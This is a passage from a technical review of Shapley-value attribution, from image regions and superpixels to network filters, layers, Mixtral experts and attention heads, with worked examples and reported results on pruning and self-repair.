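A network doesn't score a group of regions by averaging their separate scores. If an egret scores 0.9 alone and four background regions score 0, the average is 0.18, but the whole photograph may score 0.95. Conversely, two regions could each score 0.6 for "dog" but only 0.1 together, if together they look like a wolf.

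The proof also requires the parts to have nearly equal scores. But O-Shap keeps merging until one region covers the whole image, so it must eventually join the egret to the background. The printed merging rule is also incomplete, because it minimises the total difference between merged regions, and this total is smallest when nothing merges. The program therefore needs another rule to force mergers.

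Building the tree from the model's own scores makes sense if the boundaries that matter to the model don't follow colours, but regions with similar scores don't necessarily have related content. For example, a car wheel and the road beneath it may both score almost nothing for "car" when shown alone, so O-Shap would merge them before joining the wheel to a door that scores 0.2. Parts that matter only in combination are the most likely to be grouped with the background, and their credit also depends most on the tree.

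A tree that depends on the model also weakens the linearity axiom, which Owen values satisfy only for a fixed tree. O-Shap may build different trees for two models and for their average, so the average of the two models' maps need not match the map for the averaged model. ShapBPT avoids this because its tree depends only on the photograph.

### Redundant pixels and the dummy axiom

Zhou and colleagues also reject Shapley's dummy axiom for images. In a convolutional network, removing one pixel may change nothing if its neighbours remain. They conclude that the axiom gives every pixel in a region almost no credit, even if the region as a whole matters.

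Redundant pixels are not dummies in Shapley's sense, though. A dummy adds nothing to any coalition, even one without its neighbours. If every pixel in a region were a dummy, adding them one at a time would never change the output, so the region would add nothing either. Suppose instead that the model needs any 60 of a region's 100 pixels. Whichever pixel comes sixtieth adds the full effect, and each is equally likely to come sixtieth. Each pixel therefore gets 1/100, which is small only because the region's total credit of 1 is split among so many pixels.

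In place of the dummy axiom, they propose a group version, in which every pixel in a region gets zero if the region as a whole never changes the output. They present the Owen value as the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, linearity and symmetry within groups. But the Owen value violates the group axiom. In the earlier house-price example, rooms add 20,000 dollars to the prediction and bedrooms subtract 20,000, so the pair never changes the prediction, yet the Owen values are 20,000 and −20,000. The Owen value does satisfy the ordinary dummy axiom, so there is no reason to abandon that axiom for images.

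### Superpixels and Segment Anything

Many image explainers use one fixed set of regions as players instead of a tree. The regions are often superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a common method for making them, clusters pixels by colour and position. An image can have more than a hundred superpixels, too many for exact Shapley values, so *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) approximates each superpixel's value from its combinations with neighbouring superpixels.

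The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a network trained to outline objects and their parts. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues use SAM's regions as players in a flat Shapley calculation. They draw 50,000 samples per image, which would take more than a day with the original network, so they train a small substitute for each image. The substitute receives a list of visible regions, imitates the original network's internal features and reuses its last layer.

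The table compares this method with LIME and Kernel SHAP on superpixels. The scores are percentages, from tests that restore or remove the regions in order of importance:

| | Restoring, ImageNet | Removing, ImageNet | Restoring, COCO | Removing, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM regions, Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| Superpixels, LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 | 79.0 | 17.3 |
| Superpixels, Kernel SHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 20.1 |

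Higher scores are better for restoring and lower scores are better for removing. The methods differ in their substitutes as well as their regions. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the SAM regions but used a simple linear substitute, and the restoring scores were 78.1 on ImageNet and 74.9 on COCO. The COCO score is below LIME's score with superpixels, so much of the improvement may come from the better substitute.

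For each of 200 images, three of six graduate students also chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and for 137 of these they chose Explain Any Concept.

With a flat set of players, an analyst can't refine a region if SAM has missed an important detail. SAM's regions don't form a tree by themselves, because they can overlap and leave gaps. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) builds one by discarding regions of fewer than 500 pixels, placing a region below a larger one if most of it lies inside, and assigning uncovered pixels to the nearest region. An analyst can then score whole objects first and split only the most important ones into parts.

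Knab and colleagues compute the scores with LIME, but a similar tree could support nested Owen values. Rashid and colleagues leave this for future work and mention that such a tree would not be binary, which is a small obstacle because their appendix gives a formula for groups with any number of parts.

Masking remains a problem even when regions follow the picture precisely. *LCE* (2024) computes Shapley values for regions in ultrasound images and finds that a benign tumour looks much like the black patches used as masks. The model classified an entirely black image as benign with 96% probability, so hiding a region can add evidence for "benign".

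### Changing only the regions

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separate the choice of regions from the choice of formula. They explain 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, using either a 7×7 grid or SLIC with 49 starting points, so the number of players is about the same. Their score is the model's average output when the least important pixels disappear first, minus its average output when the most important ones do. It doesn't use object outlines. The averages, in percentage points, are:

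| Formula | Grid | SLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 |

Switching from the grid to SLIC raised every score by more than two points, whereas the formulas differed by at most 1.2 points on the same regions. The switch is better evidence for using regions that follow the picture than a comparison of complete methods, because little else changes. The number of samples mattered even more. With randomly chosen masks, Kernel SHAP's score rose from 6.8 with 50 samples to 22.3 with 400.

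The best regions depend on the kind of image. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tested four superpixel methods on biological images and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the method. Compact-Watershed agreed best with areas marked by a person, and Quickshift, LIME's usual method, agreed least.

Scanned documents are a harder case for superpixels, because their content lies in text and layout. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, use LIME to explain a ResNet50 that sorts scans into types such as invoices and forms. They vary only the regions:

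| Regions | Agreement between repeated runs | Restoring regions | Removing regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |

Text boxes score best on both restoring and removing. Telnoff and colleagues attribute such results to regions that match the document's structure. But the plain grid, which is drawn without regard to content, also beats SLIC on two of the three measures. With only 16 players, the grid leaves LIME fewer effects to estimate from the same number of samples. Agreement between runs fell to 0.615 when the researchers combined text boxes with a fine grid of 30×10 cells, so the number of regions matters as well as their shape.

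The choice of regions also decided whether an analyst would notice a serious flaw in the model. Many scans carry an identification code that reveals the document type, and the network had learned to use it. In a sample of 60 scans, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC merges the small code with the background around it.

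The comparison somewhat favours the text boxes because they were used to select the 15 scans. A fairer count would also include scans where SLIC ranked the code first and the boxes did not. Even so, an analyst who saw only the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut in those ten scans. A measure based on overlap with the meaningful parts of a document would have penalised the maps that revealed the shortcut.

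## Filters, layers and experts inside neural networks

LIME with text boxes showed that the document classifier relied on identification codes, but not which parts of the network respond to those codes. To find such parts, researchers leave the input whole and treat the network's components as the players. The contribution function $v(S)$ is then the accuracy, or another output, of the network when only the components in $S$ work. Researchers ablate the other components by fixing their activations (the numbers they pass on) at zero, at an average or at a value from another input.

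In most of these studies, $v$ measures performance on a whole dataset, so a component's value describes its general role rather than its part in one prediction. Because later components work on the output of earlier ones, large interactions among many players are likely, and those are the interactions that make grouping matter.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied this idea to Inception-v3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The players are 17,216 filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across the image, or the output of earlier filters, to detect one pattern, such as vertical stripes.

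A filter is already a group of activations, one for each image position. In the parts of Inception-v3 that work on a 35×35 grid, each filter has 1,225 activations, and Neuron Shapley switches them all on or off together. This grouping is easy to defend because the filter uses the same weights at every position. But the filter's Shapley value does not show where in the image the filter matters, and it may differ from the sum of the values the 1,225 activations would get as separate players.

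To ablate a filter, Ghorbani and Zou replace its output with the mean of that output over a set of validation images. The next layer still receives a signal of typical strength, but one that carries no information about the current image. They do not retrain the network afterward.

They write that the values add up to the full network's accuracy, $v(N)$. Strictly, the sum is $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, because guessing is right about 0.1% of the time. It is large for a network that distinguishes men from women, because always giving the same answer is right for half of a balanced dataset.

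With 17,216 players, even sampling takes a long time. The algorithm draws a random order of the filters, removes them one at a time from the full network and records each change in accuracy. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm counts the remaining contributions in that order as zero. This truncation makes the calculation about ten times faster.

Treating the search as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a limited number of trials must be divided among options with unknown rewards, gives a further saving of about the same size. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest estimate. If that estimate is 0.2 percentage points, a filter with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 almost certainly belongs in the top 100 and one with an interval from −0.1 to 0.1 almost certainly doesn't,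 so neither needs more samples. A filter with an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 could still fall on either side, so the algorithm keeps sampling it. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.988).

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. With 30 gone, fewer than 0.2% of the total, the network did no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Choosing filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, required removing twice as many for a similar effect.

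Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, and everything after them depends on their output. Losing them can therefore disrupt thousands of intact filters, so it would be wrong to conclude that 30 filters do most of the classifying.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class, with $v$ defined as the share of that class's images that the network recognises. They first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 of the remaining filters for "carousel" reduced recognition of carousels to 8%, compared with 40% when neuron conductance was used to choose the filters, while overall accuracy stayed intact. One of the main filters for "dumbbell" responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

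### Removing filters to repair a network

Filters with negative values lower the measured performance, so removing them may improve a network without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on a SqueezeNet that classifies faces as male or female. They calculated the filters' values from its accuracy on PPB, a benchmark with equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men. Zeroing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by neuron conductance raised the average to only 88.7%. Ghorbani and Zou also measured these gains on PPB, so the gains on other faces may be smaller.

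For adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make the network misclassify it, they defined $v$ as the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Because Shapley values are linear, a filter's value is its contribution to the attack's success rate minus its contribution to accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-ranked filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy from 74% to 67%.

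Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack. Attacks built on other networks, without access to the modified one, became 37% less successful on average. Removing filters is therefore useful mainly against attackers who cannot inspect the network.

### The method's origin in lesion studies

Neuroscientists had used Shapley values in a similar way for years. They traditionally inferred what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it, but damage to one region may have no visible effect if another can take over. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which compares performance after damage to many combinations of regions. They tested it on a model of the circuit that controls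 swimming in lampreys and on experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

The choice of players often depends on what an experimenter can damage. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analysed experiments on the worm *C. elegans* in which a laser destroyed neurons in left-right pairs, so the eight pairs were the players. The experimenters had tested 31 of the 256 combinations, and a regression model predicted the rest. One pair, ASH, had a negative value for moving towards attractive chemicals, which fits later evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxic ones.

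Stroke lesions can extend beyond the regions under study. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses 150 regions from a brain atlas as players and adds another player for the rest of the brain.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied MSA to a small network that plays the video game Space Invaders. They computed values for its neurons by silencing them and, separately, for its connections by cutting them. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single cut, but silencing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections did no harm.

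Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input from neuron −4 activates it, and a loop from the neuron to itself inhibits it. A simplified game with these two connections explains the result. Let $v$ be 0 if the input is present without the loop, because the player then freezes, and 1 otherwise. The loop adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the input, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The input subtracts 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the loop, so its Shapley value is −0.5. If the two connections are merged and treated as one, their joint Shapley value is 0.

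In the full experiment, the loop also had a large positive value and the input a large negative one. Neuron 0 was the most valuable neuron when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed it in combination with others. Only the test that removed one neuron at a time did not show its importance.

### From small networks to Mixtral's experts

Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning? Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, extended MSA to much larger models. Their players were neurons in small networks, 1,987 filters in the image generator DCGAN, and 256 experts in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They set the activations of ablated neurons and filters to zero and excluded ablated experts from the model.

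They also keep the whole output instead of reducing it to one score. If the output is an image, each filter gets a Shapley value for every pixel, and these values form a map of the filter's contribution to the image. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging a filter's map gives its Shapley value for the average brightness of the image, which is a simple summary of the map.

An expert is one of several parallel blocks in a layer. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. Dixit and colleagues estimated the experts' Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the experts and found one dominant expert in the first layer and many redundant ones elsewhere. An expert with a low value adds little on average, but removing all the low-valued experts at once could still harm the model, because each may be dispensable only while the others remain.

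*SHAPE* (2026) does not use ablation. It records which experts in a layer the router activates together, and treats an expert as more replaceable if the experts usually activated with it are often activated together without it. The paper presents the score as Shapley-style, not as an exact Shapley value. Collecting the records takes little compute, but experts that are often activated together without a third one may be processing different text, so they could not necessarily replace it.

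### Whole layers of language models

Layers are natural players in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, because each layer adds its output to a running state that a skip connection carries past the layer. If an engineer deletes a layer but keeps its skip connection, the state reaches the next layer unchanged.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, split each transformer layer into an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. In Mixtral the feed-forward layer consists of the eight experts. Their $v$ is accuracy on six sets of questions. They call the three layers with the highest Shapley values in each model "cornerstone layers", and these always include the first attention layer and the first feed-forward layer.

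| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three layers' share of the total value | 29.1% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Average performance drop, one cornerstone layer removed | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| Average performance drop, one other layer removed | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Removing a cornerstone layer usually reduced the Llama models to chance accuracy, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. These removal tests are strong evidence that the early layers matter. The Shapley shares are less reliable, because Zhang and colleagues remove at most four layers at once, and only neighbouring ones. If layers 10 and 40 could replace each other, for example, both would appear useless because the sampling never removes them together. A full calculation would credit each of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the less important layers overlap in function, but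 their method would miss any overlap between distant layers. They acknowledge that the sampling may introduce bias.

*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each whole transformer layer as a player and assumes that a model with no layers has an accuracy of 0. On questions with four options, guessing would give 25%. The assumption affects only the contribution of the first layer in each ordering, so in a model with 32 layers it adds 25/32, or about 0.8 percentage points, to each layer's value. The ranking stays the same, but the layers' percentage shares move closer together.

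In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) delete the layers with the lowest Shapley values. Their $v$ is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They run the model with many random sets of layers, train a very small network to predict the results, and use its predictions to estimate the Shapley values.

Removing 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B with Ding and colleagues' Shapley ranking gave a perplexity of 38.1 on the WikiText2 collection, compared with 58.1 for SLEB, the best of the other methods. SLEB did slightly better when only three layers were removed. It also did much better on WikiText2 when 12 layers were removed from Llama 3 8B (126.9 against 304.5), although the Shapley ranking did better on the other two text collections. The Shapley ranking is therefore often, but not always, better for heavy pruning.

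Ding and colleagues give an example of how testing layers one at a time can mislead. Layers 27 and 10 do the least damage when each is removed alone, and removing both gives a perplexity of 15.45. Removing layers 10 and 11 instead gives 15.43. The difference is tiny, and a Shapley ranking would not guarantee finding the better pair either.

The choice of ablation can matter more than the choice of formula. *TACTICL* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for the layers of transformers that make predictions from tables. When it deletes layers, losing layer 0 does by far the most harm. When it replaces them with substitutes instead, layers 0 to 2 are safe to compress and layer 11 is the one to leave alone. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) makes layers narrower instead of removing them, and notes that if the resulting errors were independent and simply added up, testing each layer alone would give its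 Shapley value. Values from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the players have the same name:

| Study | Players | What replaces an absent player | What $v$ measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou | filters | its mean output | accuracy, or attack success minus accuracy |
| Dixit and colleagues | neurons, filters, experts | zero, or exclusion for experts | the model's full output |
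| Zhang and colleagues | attention and feed-forward layers | nothing; the state passes through | accuracy on questions |
| Ding and colleagues | transformer layers | nothing; the state passes through | perplexity |
| *All for 1-Bit* | transformer layers | a narrower version of the layer | error in predicting text |

### When a layer's value differs from the sum of its filters

A layer is a group of filters, so the dividend rule applies to it as it does to columns or pixels. Suppose layer A has four filters and layer B has one. When everything works, the network's accuracy is 60 percentage points above chance. Layer B's filter is always necessary, but layer A's filters may be redundant (any one is enough), jointly necessary (all four must work) or additive (each adds 15 points if B works). Layer A's value, in percentage points, is:

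| Layer A's filters | Loss if one is removed | Flat value of each | Summed value of layer A | Group value of layer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| Jointly necessary | 60 | 12 | 48 | 30 |
| Additive | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 30 |

The group value is always 30, because each layer is useless without the other. The summed value depends on how the work is divided inside layer A. If layer A's filters are redundant, layer B's filter gets credit in every order unless it comes first among the five filters, so it receives 48 points.

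The dividends show where the 18 missing points go. Each interaction includes B's filter and one or more of A's. There are four pairs worth 60 points each, six triples worth −60, four sets of four worth 60, and one set of five worth −60. The flat Shapley value gives layer A one-half of each pair, two-thirds of each triple, three-quarters of each set of four and four-fifths of the set of five:

$$60\left(4\cdot\tfrac12 - 6\cdot\tfrac23 + 4\cdot\tfrac34 - \tfrac45\right) = 12.$$

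When layer A is treated as one player, it gets half of every dividend. The dividends add up to 60, so it gets 30. In the additive case, all dividends belong to pairs, and grouping changes nothing.

An engineer deciding whether to remove layer A should use the full 60-point loss from removing it, rather than 12 or 30. That number appears in a third kind of calculation, common in pruning, which treats only one layer's filters as players and leaves all other layers intact. In *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) proposed using Shapley values to choose which filters to prune, and found that they did better than other rankings when little data is available.

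Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, define the game one layer at a time. In their example, accuracy is 90% with all three nodes of a layer and 10% with none, so the nodes' Shapley values must add up to 80 points. Two nodes get 25 each, so the third must get 30, not the 30.3 printed in the paper.

Such values can rank filters within a layer, but adding them up across layers counts some effects several times. In the example above, layer A's filters and layer B's filters would each total 60 points, although the whole network is only 60 points above chance. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) also defines a separate game for each layer and sets the value of an empty layer to 0. The values of each layer's neurons then add up to the value of the whole model, so the totals cannot show which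 layer matters most.

Training can change how redundant the filters are. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switches filters off during training and so encourages redundancy. Its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and it tolerated the removal of almost half its filters, those with the lowest values. Yet removing the top 30 still ruined its performance. If dropout makes a layer's filters more redundant, the layer's summed value can fall even though the network depends on the layer as much as before.

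No published study appears to compare a layer's group Shapley value with the sum of its filters' values in the same network. Fakhar and Hilgetag come close by computing values for both neurons and connections, but most connections link two different neurons. For example, silencing either neuron −4 or neuron 0 removes the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0. The neurons therefore do not divide the connections into separate groups, so the neurons' values are not group Shapley values of the connection game.

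The two studies of Mixtral can also be partly compared. Dixit and colleagues average the values of the eight experts in each layer, which ranks the layers in the same order as summing the values would. Their most important expert is in the first layer, and Zhang and colleagues find that the first layer of experts is among the most important layers. But the studies use different tasks, ablations and sampling methods, and Zhang and colleagues include attention layers as players, so the sizes of the values are not comparable.

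A direct test would not need much compute. A convolutional network with five layers has only 32 coalitions of layers, and Ghorbani and Zou's sampling could supply the filter values if it continued until all of them were accurate, not just the top 100. Both calculations would need to use the same images and the same mean ablation. The difference between each layer's value and the sum of its filters' values would then measure how much the choice of player matters in a trained network.

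## Attention heads and circuits in language models

Each attention layer of a language model contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with high weights to the current position. As players in a Shapley game, heads are smaller than layers. Researchers also group heads from different layers into circuits, sets of components that together carry out one identifiable task.

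### The indirect-object circuit

In the classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Their contribution function is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averages 3.56, and the right name scores higher in 99.3% of sentences.

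"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output using path patching. This method replaces the signal that one head sends to a chosen later component with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls sharply, that connection matters. The paper identifies 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

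| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | mark each token with the one before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect that "John" has already occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the same thing with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
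| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the name they focus on |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers stop working |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Only four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers in the intact model. The ablation also made the negative heads lower the right name's score less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

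### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose $v$ is 1 if at least one of two heads works and 0 otherwise. Ablating either head alone leaves $v$ at 1, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the heads can be added. The first head adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 1/2. The pair gets 1 when treated as a single player.

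Here the group value equals the sum of the two heads' Shapley values. If the two heads also need an S-inhibition head, the game becomes the earlier one with two substitutes, and merging them raises their combined credit from 1/3 to 1/2.

We can make the game more realistic by using the measured 5% drop. Let $v$ be 1 if the name movers work, 0.95 if only the backups work, and 0 if neither group does. Ablating the name movers lowers $v$ by 0.05, and ablating the backups doesn't change it. The Shapley values are 0.525 for the name movers and 0.475 for the backups.

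The backups get nearly half the credit, although they contribute little to the answer in the intact model. This is useful to someone who wants to disable the behaviour and needs to know what else to remove. But 0.475 is misleading as an account of how the intact model produced "Mary", because the Shapley value averages over all coalitions and the intact model is only one of them.

### Self-repair in other models

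Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from training with dropout. A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may therefore encourage such compensation, but it isn't necessary for it. The researchers gave the model factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20.

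Compensation can also come from heads that normally oppose the answer. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the negative name movers lower the score of a name that earlier heads already favour, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. The paper attributes 39% of the resulting self-repair to the two negative heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the right token's score without passing through other components. They define

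$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair, and it occurred for many heads in later layers across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's score rose after the ablation.

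Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation, a step that divides the model's running state by its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect},$$

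where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the sizes before and after ablation. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the state shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss.

Normalisation depends on the outputs of all heads together, so it can create the large interactions that make grouping matter, even among heads that do not use each other's output.

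### Which heads harm a multilingual model?

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to find attention heads that lower a model's accuracy. The players are the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual model they fine-tuned only on English examples. They ablate a head by multiplying its output by zero. For each language, $v$ is the accuracy on 512 examples minus the accuracy with every head switched off.

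Held and Yang tested the effect of removing attention heads with clearly negative Shapley values on two tasks. The first was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing between four and nine heads per language raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 percentage points over 15 languages. The second task was to label parts of speech. Seven of 13 languages had no clearly negative heads, but in Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. These gains are convincing because Held and Yang chose the heads on development data and measured accuracy on separate test data.

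A head's value also depended on the language. In the sentence task, head 5 in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

To save time, Held and Yang used the sampling method from Neuron Shapley but stopped each random removal order once fewer than half of the heads remained. If two heads can replace each other, each gets credit only when it is removed second. This happens in half of all orders, but it happens before the cut-off in only about an eighth. Each head's value therefore falls from 1/2 to about 1/8, or to 1/4 if the average excludes orders that stop before reaching the head. The cut-off works for mild pruning, which leaves most heads in place, but it hides much of the redundancy that makes Shapley values useful here.

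### Interactions among heads

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured interactions directly. Their players are the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and $v$ is the accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They tested 5,000 random sets of heads in about two and a half hours on one GPU, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the accuracy of any other set.

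They repeated this for layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32. When they used the predictions to decide which heads to keep, the pruned model did better on the remaining 111 questions than one pruned using a linear method that ignores interactions. Interactions, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers.

Part of the within-layer interaction may come from the ablation method. After setting some heads in a layer to zero, Butler and colleagues scale up the layer's remaining heads to compensate, so with 16 of 32 heads left, each counts double. Heads in the same layer would therefore interact even if their original contributions were additive. But this scaling does not by itself explain why the interactions grow with depth.

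The interactions in *ProxySPEX* are Fourier coefficients, not dividends. They express $v$ as

$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

so the sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of the heads in $T$ are present. For a set of three heads, the flat Shapley value gives each head $-2F(T)/3$. If we merge two of them, their signs cancel and the term depends only on the third head, which gets the whole $-2F(T)$. Terms for an even number of heads contribute nothing to Shapley values, with or without groups. The paper reports the total strength of interactions within and across layers but does not separate odd from even sets, so its totals cannot show how much merging a layer's heads would change the credit.

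### Do the effects of heads add up?

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that the effects of the few important heads are roughly additive. They zero out random groups of heads, measure accuracy each time, and fit a linear model that gives most heads an effect of zero. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the five heads most important for grade-school maths problems lowered accuracy on those problems by 60.5 percentage points and accuracy on general benchmarks by 1.0.

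They also compared this method with two searches that remove heads one at a time. One search tests each head once and takes the top five. The other removes the most important head, tests all the others again, and repeats this until it has five. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, removing the chosen five lowered accuracy by the following number of points:

| Task | One round of tests | Retesting after each removal | Random sets |
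|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Profanity | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Number of evaluations | 1,024 | 5,120 | 100–200 |

If the heads' effects added up, both searches would choose the same five heads. Retesting did better on every task, most clearly on profanity, which is what we would expect if some heads become important only after others are removed. Random sets also remove several heads at once, which may explain their strong result on profanity. A linear model is enough to find a few critical heads with little compute, as Bair and colleagues argue, but it is a poor basis for dividing credit among heads that can replace each other.

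### Other recent scores for heads

Shapley values for heads measure different things in several studies from 2026. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses average SHAP values to choose which heads to switch off in tasks such as predicting brackets and operators in code. Few heads have values far from zero. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the players are inputs to a separate classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. The method leaves all heads on, so a head with a high value helps to predict errors but does not necessarily cause them.

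Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats the heads in one layer as players. $v$ is the joint entropy of the positions to which the heads give the most weight, so it measures how much these positions vary over 500 maths problems, not performance. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads has an interaction of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the maximum possible with 500 examples. The figure therefore reflects the sample size rather than how BERT works.

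The paper also reverses the sign of the pairwise dividend, so heads that duplicate each other gain credit when they should lose it. Even so, removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to only 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. This is likely because heads whose attention hardly varies also get low scores, and removing them often does little harm.

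### Queries, keys and values

The parts of an attention head can also be players. The head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, and the match between query and key determines each token's weight. It also computes a value for each of these tokens, which contains the information the head copies.

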